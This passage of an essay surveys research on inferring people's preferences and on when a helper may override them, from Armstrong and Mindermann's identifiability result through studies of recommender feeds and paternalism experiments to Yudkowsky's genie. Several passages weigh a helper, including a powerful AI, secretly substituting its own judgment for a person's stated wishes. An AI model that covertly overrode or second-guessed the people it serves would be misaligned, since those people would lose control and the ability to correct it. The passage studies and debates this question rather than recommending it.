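This model does not allow α to be negative, which rules out the possibility that Alice hates the café and always does the opposite of what would please her. Her behaviour would be exactly the same in that case, because reversing the signs of α and all her utilities leaves α × EU(*a*) unchanged for every action, and so leaves every prediction unchanged.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. Their argument, applied to Fred, goes like this:

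1. Suppose the helper already knows what Fred would do in every possible situation, so that watching him longer would teach her nothing.
2. She wants to divide this behaviour into Fred's values and his *planner*, which is whatever turns his values into actions, including all his biases.
3. Any values fit his behaviour if the planner is strange enough. For instance, a planner might make him do exactly what he does whatever he values.
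4. Preferring simple explanations does not solve this, because some of the worst readings of Fred are among the simplest.

Here are three such readings, with the sensible one last:

| | What Fred values | How he chooses | What to give him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Having box A | Picks what he values most | Box A |
| Anti-rational | Not having box A | Picks what he values least | Box B |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Points at A by reflex | Either |
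| Mistaken | The diamond | Sensibly, but thinks it is in A | Box B |

Asking Fred what he wants does not show which reading of him is correct, because his answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. If he says he wants the diamond and looks crushed when box A turns out to be empty, someone who reads him as rational can add that he values saying those words and making that expression.

The fourth reading is probably more complex than the first three, although most people will feel that it is simpler and that the others are contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the values and the planner. Any such program has to contain enough to reproduce all of Fred's behaviour, and adding "he values whatever he does" then takes only a line or two more. The fourth, correct reading also has to specify how strong each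 of his biases is and when it operates. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of Fred would need many such details.

They call this last step a conjecture, and support it with evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently and that individuals change their minds about what is rational. But the problem doesn't depend on the conjecture. Anyone who finds the correct reading can reverse both signs and get another reading of almost the same length, in which Fred dreads diamonds and plans sensibly to get what he dreads. A helper who believed this would correct his mistake about the boxes and then give him box A.

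*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares such readings to two theories that make identical predictions. Choosing between them makes no difference to prediction, but it matters a great deal to a helper, because different readings of Fred call for different boxes. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, without further assumptions, whatever the helper does could turn out to be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

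### Assumptions that would help

The result applies to people as well as machines, yet people judge what others want all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. They think a few such assumptions might be enough for a machine to learn the rest from data.

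The most useful assumption is probably that people's actions usually promote what they value. This rules out the anti-rational and indifferent readings of Fred. The helper also needs to assume that people value things like diamonds more often than particular boxes, and that they make certain kinds of mistake. Psychology can supply a list of common mistakes, though psychologists had to assume something about people's aims before they could call anything a mistake. If nearly everyone who hears about Fred says that he made a mistake, a machine can also take that as evidence that he did. Such judgements are less useful where people disagree about what is rational, and a helper who relies on one culture's judgements may give people from another culture things they don't want.

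A third possible source is the mind's internal workings. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player with a very strong hand calls, although her opponent has been betting confidently. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. If she were a computer program, we could check whether it estimated the chance of winning from the cards or from the opponent's behaviour. But we would have to trust that a quantity labelled "chance of winning" really was that estimate, and a human brain has no such labels.

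*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that when people must choose between two options without knowing the facts, greater uncertainty makes it easier to learn how they weigh one kind of error against the other. A doctor who treats only obvious infections and sends home only healthy patients reveals nothing about this trade-off. But if she starts treating when the chance of infection reaches 20%, she is acting as if missing an infection were four times as bad as treating someone needlessly, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. The method can work even when her decisions are not the best possible, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that it must still assume something, such as that she is trying to avoid errors rather than make them.

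### Asking people to reflect

If clicks and choices are ambiguous, a helper can ask people what they want, but their first answers may be vague. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 short statements by people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. But people who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it, including claims with sources, expert opinion and unpopular views. The statements averaged 40 words and came from a survey of about 20 questions that typically took 13 minutes, so they record what came to mind first. Several recent projects try to give people more help working out an answer.

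In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used a language model as an interviewer. In their first study, 21 people watched a simulated farm worker pick apples and collect rubbish among orchards belonging to different workers, then said whether it was behaving respectfully and why. The language model guessed which features mattered to them, suggested others they might consider, and asked for their reaction. It then showed them the case where its prediction was least certain. Afterwards, it used the whole conversation to predict how each person would judge new cases.

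It was right 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a similar system that collected examples and explanations without the reflective dialogue. Guessing would score 50%. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and the two systems scored 65% and 53%. But a simple conventional program trained on 30 of each person's own decisions scored 79% on the car dilemmas, so talking may not be the best method when someone is willing to judge that many cases. The same kind of program scored only 59% on respect. People's ideas of respect varied widely. One participant cared only whether the worker stayed in its own orchard, while three others each considered seven features.

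Social media feeds raise the problem because they learn mainly from what people watch. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user as having a reflective side, which decides whether to start watching or listening, and an impulsive side, which decides how long to go on. The algorithm recommends whatever will keep users engaged longest. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. She can teach the algorithm by refusing the singer's songs, but each time she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later.

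When the algorithm's other users make it hard for her to stand out, refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. If calm music is worth *r*₁ to her and the singer's songs are worth *r*₂, the number of recommendations she must look ahead has to exceed

r₁ / (r₁ − r₂)

With values of 10 and 8, she needs to look five recommendations ahead. If she is less patient, she will listen to the singer, and the algorithm will shape her behaviour instead of her shaping its recommendations. Shirali shows that a button for expressing disinterest can help, even though pressing it is a small nuisance, because it lets her state a preference without giving up the music completely. If the singer's songs keep her listening twice as long as calm ones and pressing the button takes 1 off the value she gets, she needs to look only 3.5 recommendations ahead.

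In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a browser extension of the same name that does much of this work for users of YouTube Shorts, a feed of very short videos. Users write down what they want to see more of or avoid. As they scroll, Compass asks whether particular videos fit these preferences, suggests new ones and summarises what they have been watching. It also removes unwanted videos, inserts wanted ones, and simulates viewing in the background to influence YouTube's recommendations. Eight people used it for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Seven others used a version without the prompts, and had to start the background simulation themselves whenever their feed drifted from their preferences.

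| | Compass | Without continuous support |
|---|---|---|
| Videos matching what users asked to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watching time spent on such videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |

The groups differed strikingly in their changes to preferences, and one person in the comparison group forgot that the tool existed. The better feeds are weaker evidence for reflection, because Compass also ran far more background simulations, an average of 21.5 per person compared with 5.9. Barua and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to these extra simulations. Compass users felt more in control of their feeds, but they were not significantly more likely to say their time was well spent. They mostly asked for particular topics, such as the history of the Beatles, and seldom considered how much they wanted to watch.

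Another approach is to ask people again after they have acted. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, had eight people rate their conversations with chatbots during two weeks of ordinary use. When a related email arrived, such as a booking confirmation, a browser extension showed them the conversation and prompted them to rate it again. They rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. They changed their trust rating for 40 of these, lowering it for 32. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, and then learned that the policy no longer existed.

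The fall in trust was the only statistically significant change among the five in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' main comparison, and it was barely significant, so it could easily be due to chance. They also cannot tell whether people's judgement had improved or they simply had the benefit of hindsight, and the repeated questions may have made people more critical. One participant said the surveys had made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her. Still, the person with the outdated policy had clearly learned something, and a rating taken straight after the conversation would not have reflected it.

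### Revealing a preference or creating one

Participants in Blair's study often changed their definitions of respect during the dialogue, sometimes because the language model had suggested something new. They judged the test cases only afterwards. The 68% therefore measures how well the system predicted opinions it had helped to form, and part of its advantage may come from having influenced them. If they had also judged some cases beforehand, Blair and colleagues could have measured how much the dialogue changed the participants' judgements.

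Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research suggesting that people form many preferences while choosing, talking and answering questions. The wording of a question can sway the answer. For example, patients may respond differently to a proposed operation depending on whether the surgeon quotes survivals or deaths. After a hard choice, people often come to like what they chose more and what they rejected less, especially if they had no strong preference to begin with. Any method of asking people what they want may therefore change their preferences.

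Shirali's model instead assumes that the woman's reflective side already knows how much each kind of music is worth to her. It also treats the reflective side's ranking as her true interest. That is plausible when she is trying to work, but it is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Observing her for longer would not prove it.

Both views seem right about some cases. Someone who has complained for years about wasting evenings on video-game clips, and then tells Compass to hide them, is expressing a preference she already had. But few people had any view on how a simulated apple picker should treat its neighbours before they took part in Blair's study, so there was much less to reveal. None of these studies tested for the difference, but a researcher could do so by giving similar people different suggestions, chosen at random, and asking them all again some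 weeks later. If they ended up wanting much the same things whatever the suggestions, reflection was probably revealing preferences they already had. Answers that followed the suggestions would show that reflection was creating at least part of what they wanted.

A preference that someone forms by reflecting can still be her own, just as a taste for chess can be her own even if a friend suggested the game. The risk that it isn't her own is greater when the helper gains from the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a company can show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that they like the product. They suggest treating a machine as *overriding* someone's values if it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves those values badly. To apply this test, we need to know her values independently of how she behaves after the manipulation. The test is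 also too broad, because under it a machine that could make her perfectly rational but leaves her as she is would be overriding her values too. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that they have not yet captured the idea of self-determination.

Kanwal and Tran propose several limits on how machines may change people. One is *reflective endorsement*, which tests whether people, looking back with the preferences they end up with, would wish things had gone differently. This would count against a feed that its users regret, but a machine could pass by making people grateful for the change. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want limits on manipulation. Enforcing them requires somebody to decide which influences qualify as manipulation.

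## When a helper may act against a stated want

Suppose a helper has worked out, correctly, that someone would want something else if she knew the facts. He still has to decide what he may do about it. A client telephones her stockbroker and tells him to sell all her shares in a company that afternoon, because she has heard that it is about to collapse. The broker knows that the rumour is about another company with a similar name. He has at least six options:

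| | What the broker does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Sells the shares | She loses money because of a false rumour |
| Inform | Tells her which company is in trouble | She doesn't believe him, or he is mistaken |
| Ask | Finds out why she wants to sell | It takes time and may annoy her |
| Delay | Offers to sell tomorrow if she still wants to | The price falls overnight |
| Substitute | Keeps the shares, or sells only a few | He has misjudged what she wants |
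| Refuse | Tells her that he won't do it | She needs the money and has to find another broker |

A helper can act against a stated want openly or in secret. Fred's helper, for example, could hand him box B or quietly move the diamond into box A. Acting openly lets the person object and correct the helper if he has misunderstood her, which she cannot do if he acts in secret.

The client's mistake is a strong reason to tell her the truth, but usually a much weaker reason to ignore her instruction. If the rumour was her only reason for selling, she will probably withdraw the order once she hears the truth, so the broker won't need to override it. But she may also need the money for a deposit on a flat and have mentioned the rumour only in passing. If the broker is 90% sure that the rumour is her only reason and secretly keeps the shares, there is a 10% chance that he is acting against what she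 would want even if she knew the facts. He could remove most of that risk by talking to her for a minute.

Informing people does not always change what they do. When researchers put labels in supermarkets explaining that generic drugs had the same active ingredient as the brands, sales did not change. But a helper whose information has no effect can't assume that people didn't notice or understand it, since some shoppers may have read the labels and still wanted the brand.

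### The unsafe bridge

The best-known case in which a helper has no time to warn the person comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. Mill says anyone who sees him may pull him back without taking away any real liberty, because liberty is doing what one wants and the man "does not desire to fall into the river".

Mill's permission to stop a man from crossing an unsafe bridge is narrow. Grossmann (2024) explains in *Knowledge and Freedom* that it depends on what the man would want if he knew about the danger, not on the rescuer's opinion. If the man were trying to get wet, nobody would be entitled to stop him. Mill also says that if an accident is possible but not certain, the rescuer should warn the man and then leave him alone, because nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. He makes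 exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

Philosophers call it *soft paternalism* when a helper corrects someone's ignorance or protects them from its effects, and *hard paternalism* when a helper overrides a choice that the person has made knowing the facts. The distinction doesn't depend on whether the helper uses force. Seizing a man to keep him off a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe is soft paternalism, while hiding the boots of a mountaineer who knows the risks is hard paternalism. Economists often use the terms differently, calling an intervention hard if it removes options and soft if it leaves people free to choose.

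Some philosophers would not call it paternalism to stop people from doing something they would not do if they knew the facts. Grossmann has two objections to this definition. First, a policy usually applies to many people, and some of them already know the facts. A locked gate on an unsafe bridge protects strangers, but it also stops the carpenter who knows which planks are sound. Second, somebody has to decide which facts are relevant, and people in power have often abused that judgement.

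### People who cannot be told

Urgency usually passes, and once the rescuer has pulled the man back, there is time to tell him about the bridge. If he says he understands and still wants to cross, he is in the same position as the mountaineer, and ignorance no longer justifies holding him. A helper who has no time to explain should therefore prefer whatever keeps the person's options open until there is time.

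An unconscious patient may be unable to hear an explanation for days, and doctors must choose for her, since doing nothing is also a choice. They have to rely on what she said earlier or on relatives, who predict patients' wishes correctly only about two-thirds of the time. If she is likely to wake up soon, it may be better to wait. In *Respect for what?*, Grill describes a patient under severe stress who agrees to a treatment that his religion forbids and then loses consciousness. The treatment is not urgent, and he will soon wake up. Although he clearly agreed, most people will feel that the doctors should ask him again.

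A person who will not listen is a harder case. Someone who has heard the warning and disagrees with it no longer counts as ignorant, even if he is wrong. Someone who says, "Don't tell me, I don't want to know" is still ignorant, but he knows that he is. The helper can tell him that the matter is serious without giving the details. If he still prefers not to hear them, he has chosen to take an unknown risk, and forcing him to avoid it comes close to hard paternalism. But if he ignores the warning because he thinks the speaker is a practical joker, he has a further false belief, and the helper could look for somebody he trusts to give the warning.

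### Respect for choices and for preferences

In Mill's view, stopping the man does not really infringe his liberty. Grill thinks it goes against the man's choice to cross, which deserves respect, but that the reasons to stop him are much stronger. He holds that people's choices, actual preferences and informed preferences all deserve respect. When these conflict, a helper can't follow all of them, so whatever he does involves some moral loss. Grill does not count this as a moral failing, because the helper cannot avoid it.

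Grill's argument for respecting choices starts with a vegetarian in a cafeteria who picks up a beef wrap by mistake. Her colleague has good reason to intervene, but it would still be somewhat disrespectful of him to replace the wrap on her tray with a hummus one. To show that her choice matters in itself, Grill changes the example so that nothing else is at stake. She is now indifferent between two hummus wraps and takes one. If her colleague replaces it with the other, she is no worse off and has lost nothing she prefers, yet he has treated her badly. One could reply that she surely prefers that people not interfere with her lunch. Grill answers that the exchange would be disrespectful even if she didn't mind, though less so. This claim is hard to test because nearly everybody would mind.

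Preferences can deserve respect even when the person has made no choice. Grill imagines a woman who always wears fashionable jackets, even for hiking. She comes on a hike without a jacket, and her friends have two to spare, one fashionable and one windproof. She thinks it is up to them which one to lend her. The windproof jacket would be better for her, but Grill thinks her friends have some reason to lend her the fashionable one.

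When a person's preferences conflict, Grill weighs them by what the person would sacrifice for each. Someone who would pay $5 to eat a cake and $7 to keep it has, on balance, a $2 preference for keeping it. Grill thinks the bridge crosser's preferences, weighed this way, would almost certainly favour stopping him, even if he were crossing despite a warning.

Whether to stop the man seems to depend on how likely the bridge is to collapse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the short cut is worth 10 to him, being left alone is worth 20, and not falling is worth 1,000. If the bridge is certain to collapse, the helper should stop him, because he gains 1,000 and loses at most 30. If the chance of collapse is one in a hundred, avoiding that risk is worth only 10, and the helper should leave him alone. The helper has to guess these numbers, and if the man hears a warning and walks on, that is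 some evidence that the guess was wrong, which is another reason to warn him first.

Grill thinks that weighing actual preferences gives the wrong answer for a more desperate man, who believes that crossing the bridge is the only way to save his family and would gladly risk his life for them. He cannot save them even if he gets across. His actual preferences, taken together, favour letting him go, but it seems callous to do so. Grill therefore gives extra weight to what he calls *true* preferences. To find them, the helper starts with the preferences his action would affect and removes as few and as weak ones as possible until the rest could all be satisfied together, given the facts. The helper removes the man's wish to save his family, because nothing can satisfy it, and keeps his wish to stay alive.

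This method doesn't require the helper to imagine a perfectly informed person, and it adds no wants that the person being helped doesn't already have. But it misses some mistakes. A man who stays indoors because of an imaginary storm counts as having a true preference for staying in, since nothing prevents him from satisfying it. The method also depends on what the helper believes is possible. Grill concludes that doctors have some reason to give an unconscious Jehovah's Witness blood even against her earlier choice, because he thinks the earthly paradise she hopes for will never exist.

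When choices and preferences diverge, Grill recommends trying to realign them, for example through education. Informing someone can do the same on a small scale. If the vegetarian's colleague tells her that her wrap contains beef, she will probably put it back herself, and the colleague will not have to override her choice.

### Mistakes about means and mistakes about ends

Many economists hold that they should judge people's welfare by those people's own views, and override what someone wants only for the sake of others. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, assumes this ideal and asks how to apply it, but she also sets out several possible grounds for it. A good life may consist in getting what one wants. Those who doubt this may still accept the ideal because they value people's autonomy, or because they doubt how well they can know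 what is good for somebody else. Robert Sugden favours another argument, that the rules people live under must be justifiable to each of them, and nobody will accept a rule as being in her interest unless it serves her interests as she sees them.

Thoma argues that the ideal leaves some room for correcting people, because they form preferences about particular options from more basic desires and can make mistakes in doing so. She adopts a test from the economist B. Douglas Bernheim, under which a choice is a mistake if the person has misunderstood her options in a way that conflicts with information available to her, and would otherwise have chosen differently. By this test, the broker's client made a mistake if she heard the right name and confused it with another. Taken strictly, the test covers the man on the bridge only if he has overlooked a sign, because someone who could not have known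 the facts has not misread the information available to him.

Correcting such mistakes is *means paternalism*, which helps people reach their own ends when they have chosen the wrong way to do so. At the end of her paper, Thoma doubts whether an anti-paternalist can accept even this. She asks why we should defer to people who are wrong about what is ultimately good for them, but not to people who are wrong about the means.

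Whether a helper may override stated wants about means more readily than those about ends seems to depend on why the helper defers to stated wants at all. Humility supports the distinction. An engineer knows more than a walker about whether a bridge will hold, but probably knows no more about whether the walker should spend his life climbing mountains or raising children. Respect for autonomy supports it less, since deciding how to pursue one's aims is a large part of running one's own life. A woman whose broker secretly corrected all her instructions might end up rich, but she would not be managing her money. Under either rationale, the broker could tell her what he knows.

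A helper who changes what people do may also change what they want, so it is hard to check afterwards whether he was right. *Agentic preferences* (Fabian and Dold, 2022) discusses *nudges*, small changes to how options are presented that leave all of them available. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein have suggested that a nudge is acceptable if people who learn about it agree that it was in their interest. Fabian and Dold find this unsatisfying. One group of researchers proposed smaller plates in cafeterias, to correct an illusion that makes people take too much food, and argued that customers were just as satisfied. But people also judge how much it is normal to eat from the size of the plate. A smaller plate may therefore introduce a new influence, and customers' satisfaction with it does not show which portion they wanted before.

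Fabian and Dold would rather base nudges on preferences that people have formed by trying things and noticing how they feel about them. Their example is someone who hopes to be an astronaut, keeps finding excuses to miss the gym, and loves her course in astrochemistry. If she isn't upset about the gym, she may conclude that a research job on the ground would suit her better. A mentor who had steered her away from becoming an astronaut at the start might have been right, but she would not have found this out for herself. So it is sometimes best for a helper to comply with a request he thinks is mistaken, provided that the mistake would do little harm and the person can learn from it.

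### Informing strangers and deciding for them

Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *Free to Fail?*, tested whether ordinary people distinguish between informing someone and overriding his choice. In August 2019, they asked 8,004 Americans to make one decision each about a stranger's bonus. The stranger would choose between $4 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. He would take the gamble because he was wrong about the odds, but would have taken the $4 if he had known them. The participants knew all this, and that one decision in five would be carried out.

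At random, half of the participants could tell the stranger the true odds, and the other half could take away his choice and give him the $4. The stranger would end up with the $4 in either case, so people who cared only about the result should have intervened equally often. They did not:

| | Stranger had miscalculated | Stranger had received wrong information |
|---|---|---|
| Told him the odds | 85.9% | 87.5% |
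| Took away his choice | 33.5% | 30.0% |

It made little difference whether the mistake was the stranger's own fault, and Republicans decided much as other people did.

Like Mill's rescuer at the bridge, participants who could only take away the choice had no way to warn the stranger. Mill would let the rescuer intervene, but about two-thirds of these participants did not intervene. The stakes were far lower and the gamble was worth $5 on average, so some of them may have thought the stranger's mistake would probably benefit him. In a second study, Bartling and colleagues required some participants to choose the stranger's bonus for him. About 70% gave him the $4 he would have wanted. The rest gave him the gamble, although they knew he would not have chosen it if he had known the facts.

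Bartling and colleagues estimate from the two kinds of decision that 34% of Americans want the stranger to get what he would prefer, but not if it means removing his choice. Another 35% would either inform him or decide for him, and 18% act on a view of his welfare that differs from his own. The researchers measured how people treat strangers but did not ask participants how they would want a stranger to treat them, which would be better evidence of what people consent to.

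Grossmann varied how much a chooser knew about a choice, again between a certain sum and a lottery. A helper could leave the chooser free or impose one of the options. Helpers were more than 60% less likely to impose anything when the chooser knew the odds, so people do seem to treat ignorance as a reason to intervene, as Mill did. They follow him less closely in what they impose, because helpers gave their own preference about as much weight as what they knew the chooser would want with full information. They also favoured the safe option, imposing the certain sum in 79.6% of cases when both people preferred it, but the lottery in only 52.2% when both preferred that. Grossmann suggests that helpers may like to impose options that nobody can regret.

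Grossmann's theory also explains why a helper might prefer not to inform people. Suppose that 60 people in 100 would take the safe option if they knew the facts, 40 would take the risky one, and the helper likes the safe one. She gives a weight of φ to her own taste and 1 − φ to what each person would want if informed. An outcome that pleases both therefore scores 1, one that pleases only her scores φ, and one that pleases only the other person scores 1 − φ. If people are ignorant, 30 of them choose the wrong option. The average scores are:

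| | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Inform everyone | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Leave them ignorant, and 30 wrongly take the risky option | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Leave them ignorant, and 30 wrongly take the safe option | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Impose the safe option | 0.68 | 0.84 |

A helper with φ at 0.2 does best to inform people. If she can't, she will impose the safe option when their mistakes lead them towards risk, but leave them alone when an equal number of mistakes lead them towards safety. A helper with φ at 0.6 would rather impose the safe option. If the rules forbid that, she prefers to leave people ignorant as long as their mistakes lead them to the choice she prefers. Grossmann calls this "paternalism by omission" and suggests it is why health officials do not correct people who overestimate the dangers of smoking.

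In the experiment, most helpers passed on the information. Those who withheld it were more likely to impose an option and to believe that the chooser's mistakes would favour the option they themselves liked. Only about 3% seemed to withhold it strategically, to give themselves a reason to intervene. That is reassuring, but these helpers had no money at stake in what the chooser did, and a company that profits from its customers' mistakes has a stronger motive to withhold information.

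### Helpers who impose their own ideals

The person in Bartling's experiment was wrong about the facts. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied people who knew exactly what they were choosing. In the summer of 2018, 303 participants in Cologne put together menus of payments from which other participants would later receive one. A typical menu was:

| | Today | In six months |
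|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 |
| Middle | €3 | €10 |
| Least patient | €5 | €1 |

The helpers could remove any options as long as they left at least one. They could also write a message or mark an option as one they advised against, so anyone who thought the €5 was foolish could say so without removing it. Even so, they removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time, the middle one 11.6% of the time and the most patient one 5.1% of the time. About 38% of the helpers never removed anything.

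In about 65% of the cases in which helpers removed options, they said the smaller menu was better for the other person. One explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself." A helper who had removed nothing wrote, "I will not dictate anyone's choice, even though I have a strong opinion."

Ambuehl and colleagues found that the helpers interfered no less when all the payments came a week later. If the helpers had been guarding against a temptation to take the €5 and later regret it, they should have interfered less in this case, because no money was available immediately. The researchers conclude that the helpers disapproved of impatience in general. The helpers did pay some attention to the other person's point of view, and were stricter with people who called themselves impatient and often regretted it than with people who were happily impatient.

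The helpers had made similar choices for themselves a few days earlier. Among those who restricted others at all, the most patient allowed other people about €1 less today than the least patient did. Helpers tended to believe that other people were like them. The least patient expected people with a free choice to take about €1.30 more today than the most patient did. As a result, 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their limits would affect, compared with 9.0% of the least patient quarter. The same pattern appeared in opinions about real policies, where lighter drinkers were more in favour of raising alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country.

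These are correlations, and the sums were small. They do not show that the patient helpers were wrong to value patience, and €15 in six months is a very good return on €5 today. But somebody who has to pay for a train home tonight may reasonably want the €5, and the helpers usually did not know such things about the people they restricted. Their confidence that a restriction was helpful was better evidence of their own ideals than of what the other person would have wanted.

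### Friends and genies

This is close to what Yudkowsky feared when he warned friends to act only on wishes at a short distance, meaning those Fred would readily agree with. The patient helpers in Cologne showed both weaknesses behind that warning, since they misjudged what other people would choose and interfered for those people's own good. Yudkowsky would apply the rule to politicians too, and says nobody should believe a politician who claims to be carrying out Fred's real will while Fred protests.

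Yudkowsky thinks a respectful friend should explain the danger of a request and then comply, but he does not think the same rule is safe for a genie. Suppose somebody gives Fred a genie that will grant any wish. Fred makes a dangerous wish, and when the genie tries to explain the danger, he indignantly tells it to stop answering back and follow orders. The genie complies. Although it has followed the rule for a friend, Yudkowsky denies that the giver has helped Fred, and sees little moral difference between "murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet".

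The genie differs from the friend in power and insight. If a friend hands Fred the wrong box, Fred is disappointed and chooses more carefully next time, but he cannot learn from a wish that kills him. The machine Yudkowsky had in mind could also examine Fred's mind and might predict his wishes far better than any friend. Great power is a reason to refuse a disastrous request, and refusing requires knowing only that Fred would hate the result. To give him something else, the machine would also have to know what he would want instead, and power alone does not give it that knowledge. A machine that is powerful but predicts people no better than a friend does should therefore refuse the fatal wish and ask Fred again what he wants.

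Yudkowsky's design includes a similar caution. If a machine early in its development finds people's extrapolated wishes too uncertain or contradictory, it can leave the problem pending and call a programmer instead of guessing.

A machine may not have the human tendency to interfere, since it did not evolve among people who competed for influence. But its builders did, and they decide which requests it treats as disastrous. If they value patience as much as some of the helpers in Cologne did, they may build a machine that prevents everyone from taking the €5.
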